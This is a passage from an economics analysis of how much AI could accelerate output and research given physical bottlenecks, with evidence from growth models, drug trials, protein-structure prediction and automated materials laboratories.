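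*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the use of AI for a task as having a fixed cost, such as training a model, plus a cost for each use. If training costs $1 million, a company that performs the task 1,000 times pays $1,000 each time plus running costs, while one that performs it a million times pays $1 plus running costs. AI may therefore replace workers easily in large operations and hardly at all in small ones. The elasticity between AI and labour in the model results from these costs, so it can change as they fall. The model covers only AI and the workers it might replace, but it gives good reason to doubt that σ is constant elsewhere.

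Jones and Tonetti's best defence against the charge of extrapolation is the history of computing. Twelve halvings in price make computation about 4,000 times cheaper, and over that range computers did not come to earn most of the economy's income. They would have if σ were well above one. But this is only one case, the input had a small cost share, and computers kept moving into new tasks throughout.

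For now, a σ between 0.3 and 0.7 is a reasonable working range, though most of the evidence for it comes from capital and labour. With cost shares of 25 to 42 percent, that range implies a fixed-input ceiling of 1.13 to 3.6 times today's output. A σ above one is possible over a limited range, but neither the pandemic nor skilled workers' wages provide good evidence that it would last.

### How to measure the right elasticity

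A better study would make cognitive work much cheaper for some firms than for others and then measure the physical inputs each firm uses. House building would suit this well. Researchers could recruit several hundred builders and give a randomly chosen half AI systems for design, scheduling, purchasing and cost estimates. They would record crew hours, machine time and materials for each house, and adjust for its size and quality.

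If cognitive work is a tenth of a builder's costs and the AI provides 100 times as much of it, the CES function predicts these savings in physical inputs per house:

| σ | Saving in physical inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 31% |

Costs vary widely between building sites, so the trial would need many houses to distinguish 4 percent from 10 percent. It would also have to last several years, because builders need time to change their methods and replace equipment. Repeating the trial as AI improves would show whether σ falls once firms have made the easy savings.

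A trial in one industry would not show how customers change what they buy when cognitive work becomes cheap. To measure that, economists would need data from many industries on prices, sales, and the amounts of cognitive and physical work that go into each product. AI is improving at different speeds at programming, design and legal work, so prices should fall earlier in some industries than in others. Economists could compare how spending shifts as prices fall.

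## The same limit in research and development

The ceilings so far don't account for new inventions. When cognitive work is unlimited, output is proportional to physical inputs, so an invention that lets every building crew do twice as much work doubles the ceiling. Every builder can use a better way of framing walls for decades, whereas a house plan serves one house.

American income per person is 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, and Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, attributes most of the rise to new ways of doing things. In the mid-nineteenth century, a covered wagon took five or six months to get from Illinois to California. A jet takes less than five hours, and no amount of clever planning would have got that speed out of wagons. (Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, is the other Jones of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues.)

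Research and development accounts for about 3 percent of the economy's spending. If research were an ordinary input with that cost share, unlimited research would raise output by about 3 percent at a σ of 0.5. Ideas last and spread, so the true gain could be far larger. But research also needs laboratories, instruments, patients for clinical trials and time, and these may limit it as crews limit house building.

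### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task model to a laboratory or company with a fixed research budget. It wants to improve some outcome Z, such as the efficiency of a solar cell or survival with a heart condition. This takes many different tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers identify a mutation, work out the structure of the protein involved, find a compound that acts on it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. The speed of progress is

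Speed = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Here r is the amount of work that goes into a task and ζ (zeta) is a constant. The exponent φ, which is not the same as Jones and Tonetti's Φ, sets whether progress gets easier or harder as Z improves. It matters only over longer periods. The immediate effect of AI depends on three other quantities:

- γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks that machines do. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.
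- C measures how good machines are at those tasks. It is the work a machine does per dollar, divided by the work a person does per dollar. A laboratory has no reason to use a machine unless C is at least 1.
- θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. It is negative, and the further it lies below zero, the more the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

θ plays the same role as ρ in the CES function, so σ = 1/(1 − θ), and a θ of −1 means a σ of 0.5. If the laboratory divides its budget in the best possible way, the model gives

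Speed relative to all-human research = [γ × C^(−(1−σ)) + 1 − γ]^(−1/(1−σ))

### Small improvements in AI

Progress in this model is proportional to the budget. Suppose machines take up a third of a laboratory's spending and become 1 percent better. The laboratory can then get the same machine work for about 1 percent less money, which frees a third of a percent of its budget and speeds up progress by the same percentage. Hulten's theorem, applied to a laboratory, says that a small improvement in machines speeds up research by the size of the improvement times the machines' share of research spending.

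Labour accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending in American and OECD statistics. Much of the remaining third pays for buildings, materials and instruments, so AI's share is less than a third. As in ordinary production, that share shrinks as the machines improve, so the rule overstates the effect of large improvements.

### The ceiling on research speed

Suppose people do all the research at first, and AI then takes over half of the tasks, doing them for free and in unlimited quantities. The laboratory moves its money to the other half, so twice as much work goes into each of those tasks. With a θ of −1, speed is the harmonic mean of the work that goes into each task. The automated half adds nothing to the denominator, because its work is infinite:

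1/(½ × ½ + ½ × 0) = 4

If AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks, each of the rest gets ten times as much work, and speed rises to 1/(0.1 × 0.1), or 100 times its old level. For any γ and θ,

Ceiling on research speed = (1/(1 − γ))^((θ−1)/θ)

The exponent equals 1/(1 − σ), so the ceiling is the same as in ordinary production when displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. In research, the budget moves to the remaining tasks instead.

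| θ | σ | 25% of tasks automated | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below −1 | Near 0 | 1.3 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the same model and the same θ, the limit is 2,500 times as high when AI is expected to do 99 percent of research tasks as when it is expected to do half.

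These figures assume that a laboratory can hire more technicians and book more equipment at today's prices. Benjamin Jones defends this assumption on the grounds that R&D is a small part of the economy. It is reasonable for one laboratory, but if AI gives every laboratory many more promising ideas at once, they will all compete for the same technicians and test facilities. If the supply of both were fixed, the limits at a θ of −1 would be 2 and 10 instead of 4 and 100.

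### Starting from today's laboratories

Real laboratories already use many machines. Benjamin Jones takes as an example a field in which machines do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending. With a θ of −1, this implies that machines do four times as much work per dollar as people would at the same tasks, and that they have already made research 1.8 times as fast as people could alone. Further advances would have these effects:

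| Advance | Speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| Machines become 10 times as good at their present tasks | 1.7 |
| Machines become infinitely good at their present tasks | 2.25 |
| The same, but only for the half of machine tasks that AI can do | 1.44 |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

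The last figure exceeds 100 because machines already do half of all tasks, and automating 90 percent of the rest brings their share to 95 percent. The fourth row shows that even complete automation only doubles the speed of research if machines are just four times as cost-effective as people. If they were barely cheaper than people, complete automation would add almost nothing.

Benjamin Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as the test of whether AI is transformative, because growth rose by a factor of 10 to 20 in the industrial revolution. In this example, AI can't achieve that acceleration until it takes over about half of the tasks researchers still do, no matter how intelligent it is. Past that point, the required machine productivity falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over 60 percent of them, machines have to become roughly 100 times as productive, but at 80 percent,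 roughly 10 times is enough. With weaker bottlenecks (a θ of −0.5), the minimum share of tasks falls from about half to 30 percent.

Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI researchers working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At a θ of −1, they would still speed up progress less than tenfold in any field where most current research work has to happen in a laboratory. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, they could speed up progress enormously.

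### How strong the bottlenecks are

The best evidence on θ comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They estimated a θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But the study compared research teams with different members, so it measures how well a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. θ could be higher or lower when unlimited analysis has to make up for a shortage of experiments.

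Benjamin Jones also argues that progress did not explode when machines became vastly better than people at some important task. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up to match. Telescopes and microscopes outperform the eye by many orders of magnitude, and the sciences that use them have not sped up to match either.

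This is a good argument against a θ above zero, but a weaker one against a θ just below zero. If calculation accounts for 5 percent of research costs, a millionfold improvement would only double the speed of research even at a θ of zero. Economists may also have already answered the easier questions, which would hide part of the gain. A θ of −1 is therefore plausible, but no one has measured θ for AI.

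Where a single mistake ruins the result, as in designing a building, θ can't be above zero. This is a reason to be careful with AI benchmarks, which usually report the percentage of correct answers and so let strength in one area offset weakness in another. Laboratories can add checking to their list of tasks, but if only people can check reliably, that becomes a bottleneck too.

The task model also leaves out much of what AI might contribute as a source of ideas. In his talk, Benjamin Jones compares research to a long hallway of closed doors, most of which open onto broom closets and a few onto palaces. Researchers mostly try the doors near their own speciality, because no one can master more than a small part of what is known. When they move further from their earlier work, their papers tend to have less impact, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An AI that has read everything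 could suggest combinations that no specialist would think of. If it chooses better directions, the same laboratory can make more discoveries with the same number of experiments. But finding a promising material or protein is often only the start of a project, and the later tasks still have to be done.

### Double bottlenecks

Faster research in one field does not speed up the whole economy by the same amount. The tasks within each field are complements, and so are the products of different fields, because people who get much better software still want houses, food and medical care. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, since slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy.

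Suppose half of all spending goes to industries in which AI raises productivity growth from 1 to 10 percent a year, while growth in the other half stays at 1 percent. Productivity across the economy at first grows 5.5 percent a year. If σ between the two halves is 0.5 and workers can move freely between them, growth falls to 3.7 percent after 20 years and 2.0 percent after 50. Growth slows because of Baumol's cost disease, as the fast industries' share of spending shrinks to a tenth after 50 years.

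A similar limit applies to health. Someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so a large increase in lifespan requires progress against many diseases at once.

The second bottleneck would be weaker if companies had their AI researchers work on the slow industries, as Coey expects. How much this helps depends on whether research in those industries, such as research on building methods, is mostly cognitive or mostly trying things out on site.

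### From faster research to faster growth

All these multiples describe the speed of research just after AI improves. The later effect depends on φ. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last, so a one-time increase in research speed raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If φ is exactly 1, making research four times as fast makes growth permanently four times as fast.

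Benjamin Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 both for the economy as a whole and for Moore's Law. In their scenario model, Korinek and colleagues use measured declines in research productivity to estimate that each 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas makes the next percentage gain about 2.9 percent harder to achieve. A permanent 1 percent increase in research therefore raises the stock of ideas by only 0.35 percent in the long run.

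In their model, ideas grow by 1.67 percent a year without AI, and only because the economy devotes a rising share of GDP to research. If AI made research four times as fast overnight and then stopped improving, their equation implies the following path:

| Years after the speed-up | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 1.30 |
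| 20 | 2.3% | 1.44 |
| 50 | 1.8% | 1.58 |
| Eventually | 1.7% | 1.62 |

A 62 percent gain is more than unlimited cognitive work would add directly at a σ of 0.5 and a cost share of one third. But the gain takes decades, and growth then returns to its original rate. A hundredfold speed-up would raise the stock of ideas about fivefold.

This weakens one of Benjamin Jones's more hopeful examples. He points out that raising growth even modestly, from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, would make people about 50 times as rich in 150 years. Unlimited AI on half of the machine tasks would raise growth by roughly that much at first, since it speeds up research by 44 percent. But with the returns that Korinek and colleagues assume, a one-time speed-up of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only 14 percent. To keep growth at 2.6 percent for 150 years, AI would have to keep making research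 faster.

### Why two models of automated research disagree

In the scenario model, automated research raises the stock of ideas, and with it labour productivity, by only 0.07 percent by 2030 in the modest scenario, 0.20 percent in the substantial one and 0.61 percent in the extreme one. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Their simulation reaches a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite, within six years.

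Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so the gap comes from what the models assume rather than from rival schools of economists.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy spends a share of its GDP on research, so AI speeds up research only as much as it raises GDP. Every physical bottleneck in the economy therefore limits research, even those that have little to do with laboratories. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030, so research is 32 percent larger. This looks too low for research that consists mostly of programming or calculation. Davidson and colleagues instead model software research as fully automated, which removes its human bottlenecks but not its need for compute. Much of the argument depends on their condition that task automation must advance fast enough to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, because the two sides disagree about whether AI can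 soon take over experiments and trials.

Growth becomes explosive in Davidson and colleagues' model when feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The feedback comes from progress in one field making research in other fields more productive, and from higher output paying for more research.

In simplified terms, 1 percent more ideas in the scenario model raises output, and therefore research, by at most about 1 percent. That extra research eventually yields another 0.35 percent of ideas, the next round yields about 0.12 percent, and the rounds die out. Growth would keep accelerating if the feedback were strong enough to make each round larger than the one before.

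Several weak feedback loops can together produce accelerating growth. In an invented example, a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 percent improvement in software and 0.5 percent in chips, while a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. Either field's loop would fade on its own. But if both fields improve by 1 percent, each improves by 1.1 percent in the next round, 1.21 percent in the one after, and so on without limit.

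The model by Korinek and colleagues has no such links between fields, and new ideas in it never help AI automate more tasks. The researchers build any gains from AI improving itself into the path they assume for AI's capabilities. They say the model can't produce explosive growth and that its estimates of innovation's effects are probably a lower bound.

The scenarios cover only three and a half years. In the extreme scenario, the increase in research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of the increase comes too late to have much effect by 2030. If it had all come in mid-2026, the gain by 2030 would have been about 1.7 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

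The result is small mainly because AI speeds up research by no more than a third, rather than because the horizon is short. In the same equation, research that became twice as fast in mid-2026 would raise the stock of ideas by about 5 percent by 2030, and research that became ten times as fast would raise it by about 35 percent.

Davidson and colleagues' six-year figure is also less certain than it sounds, because it comes from a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, gives rough odds for three feedback loops. It puts the chance that better AI software could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent, with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. Chip production has the best odds but needs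 the most new factories, so it would probably be the slowest to start. The software loop needs little construction, but a shortage of compute for experiments might hold it back, a possibility that *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines.

Models of automated research usually include another generous assumption, that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for the enormous numbers of researchers AI could supply, because people or machines can work at the same time only on problems they can divide up. If a drug programme needs five one-year experiments, and each depends on the result of the last, a million extra researchers can choose the experiments better but can't finish them in less than five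 years. Epoch AI still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

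## Evidence from laboratory and clinical research

Long before AI, maintaining a steady rate of progress took more and more research. Bloom, Charles Jones (also of Jones and Tonetti) and colleagues measured how much more in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of an outcome divided by the number of researchers working on it. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains, they count researchers by dividing research spending by the cost of a skilled worker, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as extra researchers.

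"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" presents computer chips as its clearest case of falling research productivity. Chip makers eventually needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up the doublings of Moore's Law, so research productivity in chips fell by almost 7 percent a year. It fell by about 5 percent a year in the American economy as a whole and by 3.5 percent in the search for new drugs. It also fell for most of the crops and diseases the paper covers.

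A shortage of physical inputs would produce such a decline in progress per researcher. If hospitals can enrol only so many patients in trials, twice as many chemists will not develop twice as many drugs. But productivity would also fall if researchers had found the easy ideas first, so that each further advance took more of every input. Unlimited AI chemists would soon reach a ceiling if the number of patients were fixed, but if ideas were only harder to find, they would keep making progress, though each advance would require more chemists. Chips fit the harder-ideas explanation better, because the extra spending did sustain the doublings.

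The measure is also strict because it uses percentage growth, so going from 1 billion to 2 billion transistors counts the same as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, note that when measured by absolute improvement per researcher, ideas in the chip industry have become easier to find.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the decline itself. In four decades of data on American firms, patents per unit of research spending rose, and the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined. EIG suggests that ideas may spread more slowly between firms, that the labour force grows more slowly, or that large firms use regulation to keep out rivals. Faster research would then run into limits outside the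 laboratory. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, though, because a firm can file three patents on an invention it would once have covered with one.

### Four stages of research

Economy-wide figures can't separate a shortage of ideas from a shortage of experiments. Agrawal and colleagues split research into four stages: asking a question, having an idea, designing something specific and testing it. A team might start from a faulty protein that no known drug acts on, work out what kind of molecule could bind to it, pick candidates of that kind and test them. Research productivity is the product of four terms:

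Research productivity = α × β × γ × δ

Here α and β measure how readily the team comes up with questions and ideas, γ is the chance that a tested design succeeds, and δ is the number of tests each scientist can do in a given time. (The letters have different meanings from those in earlier formulas.)

AI has so far done the most for γ. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, says a problem suits AI when it has too many possibilities to try them all, a clear measure of success, and plenty of real or simulated data. The search for drugs often meets all three conditions. There are about 10^60 drug-like molecules, according to *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), a talk based on the same work.

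Agrawal and colleagues warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process, but their model multiplies four terms, which makes bottlenecks mild. Doubling γ, the probability that a test succeeds, doubles research productivity no matter how slow the tests are. In Benjamin Jones's model of complementary research tasks, by contrast, the gain from improving one task eventually runs out. The two models are compatible because the gain from raising γ also runs out, since a probability can't exceed 1. Until then, cognitive work can replace laboratory work, because choosing better candidates reduces the number of tests needed. If one test in 50 succeeds today, perfect design would make testing 50 times as productive, and after that only faster or cheaper tests would help.

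They also assume that questions and ideas will need human judgement for roughly another decade, but their own evidence makes this doubtful. They cite a set of abstract puzzles as typical of what people do well and AI does badly. On a harder version introduced in 2025, AI systems' scores rose from low single digits to 54 percent by January 2026, compared with 60 percent for the average person. The need for physical tests doesn't depend on the assumption about human judgement.

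AI may lead scientists to ask a narrower range of questions. Oettl cites a study by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the first figure doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output.

### A drug from target to approval

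Drug development has better records than most research, so we can estimate separately how much AI could gain by thinking faster and by choosing better.

| Stage | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | What should the drug act on, and which molecule does it? | 3–5 years | |
| Phase 1, 20–100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 47% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
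| Phase 3, 300–3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1–4 years | 55% |
| Regulatory review | Is the evidence good enough? | Up to a year | 92% |

*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the length of discovery. The trial sizes and lengths are the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) typical figures, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the pass rates, which cover 2014 to 2023. Between discovery and Phase 1, researchers also test the molecule in cells and animals.

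Multiplying the four pass rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7 percent, so companies put about 15 drugs into trials for each one that reaches patients. The rate was 10.4 percent in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. It fell even though research tools improved a great deal over that decade.

Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, estimates that the whole drug development process takes up to 15 years and costs up to $2.6 billion. Oettl estimates that the trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per approved drug. The phases in the table add up to seven years at most, so part of that decade passes between trials.

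### If cognitive steps took no time

If a drug takes 15 years to develop, roughly four go to discovery, one to tests in cells and animals, and ten to trials and review. Counting all of discovery as cognitive work overstates how much time AI could save, because chemists still have to make the molecules and test them.

| Change | Years from target to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1 |
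| Discovery takes 18 months | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| Discovery takes no time | 11 | 1.4 |
| A quarter of the clinical decade disappears too | 8.5 | 1.8 |

A company has already reported the 18 months in the second row for one drug. The last row assumes that people spend a quarter of the ten years planning trials, analysing results and writing applications. That fraction is a guess, and if it were a third, the speed-up would be 2.0. Amdahl's law keeps all these speed-ups low because most of the time goes to things other than thinking. The gain is larger for a drug with short trials. If discovery takes four years out of ten, instant discovery gives a speed-up of 1.7.

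Much of this gain comes only once. If discovery became instant, drugs due in 2045 would arrive in 2041, and those due in 2046 would arrive in 2042. The number approved each year would then return to what it was, unless companies also ran more trials. Shorter cycles bring a lasting gain only where researchers need the results from one drug to design the next.

Making discovery free would also leave more money for trials. If trials take $2 billion of the $2.6 billion, the same budget could pay for 1.3 times as many drugs.

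### If fewer drugs failed

Choosing better candidates gets more drugs out of the same trials. With perfect choices, companies would need to put only one drug into trials for each one approved, instead of 15. Output would rise less than fifteenfold, though, because many of the failures happen in small, early trials that use few patients.

The table below allows for this. It assumes one trial per phase, with 60 people in Phase 1, 300 in Phase 2 and 1,500 in Phase 3, which are round numbers within the usual ranges.

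| Case | Chance of approval | People in trials per approved drug | Drugs from the same number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates of 2014–2023 | 6.7% | 5,980 | 1 |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises to 75% | 10.6% | 5,650 | 1.06 |
| Phase 2 pass rate doubles to 56% | 13.3% | 4,470 | 1.34 |
| Both | 21.3% | 4,310 | 1.39 |
| No drug fails | 100% | 1,860 | 3.2 |

A higher success rate in Phase 1 raises a drug's chance of approval by more than half but only slightly reduces the number of patients needed for trials. Keeping ineffective drugs out of Phase 2 and Phase 3 reduces that number more.

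More effective drugs could raise the gain above 3.2, because they need smaller trials. If a drug has twice the effect, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. Regulators may still ask for large trials to catch rare side effects.

Agrawal and colleagues quote Hassabis as saying that AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks, which is believable for design alone. They also quote Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Faster thinking can't do that for drugs tested as they are today. It would require either both far fewer failures and many more trials running at once, or a different way of testing drugs.

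### AI-designed drugs in trials

The best figures on failure rates come from the research institute of IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. Its researchers compared AI-assisted drug programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of the AI-assisted programmes passed Phase 1 over the latest three years, substantially more than in the comparison group. The AI-assisted programmes did about as well as the others in Phase 2, and too few have finished Phase 3 to compare.

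This pattern makes sense because most of the programmes used AI to design molecules against targets that biologists already knew. Better design can make a molecule safer and easier for the body to absorb, which helps in Phase 1. Phase 2 usually depends on whether acting on the target helps patients at all, and better molecular design doesn't change that.

The Phase 2 result is also evidence against the concern that companies might push weak drugs through Phase 1 to promote their AI, because more of those drugs should then have failed in Phase 2. Still, the group is small, and success rates across the industry did not change from the previous year. If only the Phase 1 advantage holds up, the gain is closer to 6 percent than to a factor of three.

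Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a better test of AI's ability to find targets. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI picked out both the molecule and the protein it blocks, which no one had linked to fibrosis before, according to one of the trial's lead investigators. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the developers' own paper, reports that going from target to candidate took roughly 18 months. That saves 1.5 to 3.5 years, or 10 to 23 percent of a 15-year process.

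The first trial in patients went well. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Doctors regard a change of about 80 millilitres as enough for patients to notice. But each group had only about 18 people, and many drugs that look good in trials this small fail in larger ones. A Phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026.

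Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. In its two main Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. AJMC (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60. Zasocitinib also beat an approved pill that blocks the same protein (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA should decide on approval in early 2027.

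Zasocitinib may not count as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The result shows that computation can find a better molecule for a known target, but it provides little evidence about the AI of 2026, because Nimbus identified the compound in 2020.

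Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early trial. As of November 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Discovery, animal tests and trials take a decade or more, so even excellent drugs from the AI systems of 2024 would not be on sale yet. The lack of approvals is therefore very weak evidence about how good the newer candidates are.

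### Research after AlphaFold

AlphaFold has had longer to change research. This Google DeepMind program predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Oettl describes a change from years of bench work to seconds of computing.

A 2024 study by Cavalli, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret predicted protein structures. If the laboratories had needed only a fixed amount of structural information, they could have cut staff. Economists would expect the hiring if structures and experiments are complements, because the experiments that use protein structures became more valuable when the structures became almost free. But hiring is only indirect evidence, since it doesn't measure how many more discoveries the laboratories made, which is what matters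 for growth.

A 2025 study by Kim found that AI tools speed up work in areas with plenty of data but may not lead scientists to explore areas with little data. In those areas, someone first has to run the experiments that produce the data.

AlphaFold's predictions help mainly at the start of drug development. A team that used them to choose a target in 2022 and took four years to complete discovery would only now be approaching its first trial, so trial pass rates for 2014 to 2023 reflect hardly any of AlphaFold's effect.

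### New materials and automated laboratories

In materials science, AI can produce candidates far faster than laboratories can make them. Google DeepMind's program GNoME assessed more than two million possible crystals and predicted that about 380,000 would be stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported that other researchers had by then independently made 736 of the crystals, or about one for every 500 predicted to be stable. The share has presumably risen since, but a crystal that someone has made may still be useless, too expensive or impossible to produce in bulk.

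Computed candidates can also turn out to be wrong. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to screen sponge-like materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the materials the team singled out would not bind carbon dioxide well enough. Agrawal and colleagues report that one of the scientists replied that the team had wanted to try out better methods and had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. Simulation can reduce the number of laboratory tests only to the extent that chemists can trust its results.

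Robots may do more to relieve this bottleneck. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products with little human help. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. It attempted about 3.4 targets a day, so 300 such laboratories could work through GNoME's 380,000 candidates in about a year, which would take one laboratory about 300 years.

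Using robots to make samples therefore shifts the limit on output from the number of chemists, who take years to train, to the number of robots and furnaces someone will pay for. A furnace still takes hours to heat a sample, but a laboratory can run a hundred furnaces at once.

The A-Lab also showed how a new bottleneck can appear, because its robots made samples faster than its software could correctly identify them. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The software had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and most of the supposed discoveries were probably variants of known compounds. Agrawal and colleagues expect the final check of such results to remain a human job, but better software could take over much of it, since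 reading an X-ray pattern is cognitive work.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) is widely cited, but it is not evidence of what AI does for a whole materials laboratory. The paper reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at the time of the paper, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Any forecast that relies on the study needs another basis.

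### Physical, regulatory and organisational limits

A trial that measures what a year of treatment does to the lungs must last at least a year, but this physical limit accounts for only part of the time that trials take. In the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, each patient takes the drug or a placebo for one year, yet the main results are not due until October 2029, three years after the first patient started. Much of the difference is the time needed to find and enrol 320 patients at 47 hospitals, or about seven per hospital. Generate Biomedicines will take more than two years to enrol 786 people in each of its two Phase 3 trials of an antibody for severe asthma.

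More hospitals and better methods of finding patients would shorten recruitment for clinical trials. Searching medical records for suitable patients is cognitive work, so AI could help with recruitment as well as discovery. But some diseases have few patients, and trials of many promising treatments would compete for them.

Recent figures point to organisational delays. The median time to enrol patients rose above 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026), even though trials became slightly simpler and needed slightly fewer participants. IQVIA attributes the rise mainly to the large number of cancer trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the time between one trial and the next also grew by three months. Companies use this time, which biology does not require, to analyse results, raise money, plan and negotiate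 with hospitals. AI could speed up at least the analysis and planning.

The evidence regulators require adds more time than their reviews do. The FDA accepted the zasocitinib application in September 2026 and expects to decide within about half a year. Requiring a year of treatment data adds more time than that. Rentosertib lowered several blood markers of scarring within 12 weeks, so trials could be much shorter if regulators approved drugs based on such markers. But they would also approve more drugs that improve the markers without helping patients.

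Trials therefore need not always take ten years. Zasocitinib will have gone from an identified compound to an FDA decision in about seven. If companies could enrol everyone at once and never had to wait between phases, trials like rentosertib's might take about three years. With instant discovery and one year of animal tests, the whole process would then take four years instead of 15, making it nearly four times as fast rather than 1.4 times. Trials this fast would require more hospitals, staff and willing patients, as well as better planning. In 2025 drug development was getting slower, and it took as long as at any time in the past decade.

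## Evidence from mathematics, software and AI research

If the need for patients and furnaces slows research on drugs and materials, research that needs neither should speed up much more. A mathematician works with symbols, and a programmer can try out a change within seconds. Oettl points out that in software even the testing stage is digital, so AI can repeat all four stages of research thousands of times without physical experiments. In Benjamin Jones's model, such fields can speed up enormously because AI can take over almost every task.

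### Mathematics

Finding a proof takes almost no physical inputs apart from computers. Many AI agents can try different approaches at once, and if they write a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step. Checking was a bottleneck in the A-Lab, where robots made samples faster than software could identify them.

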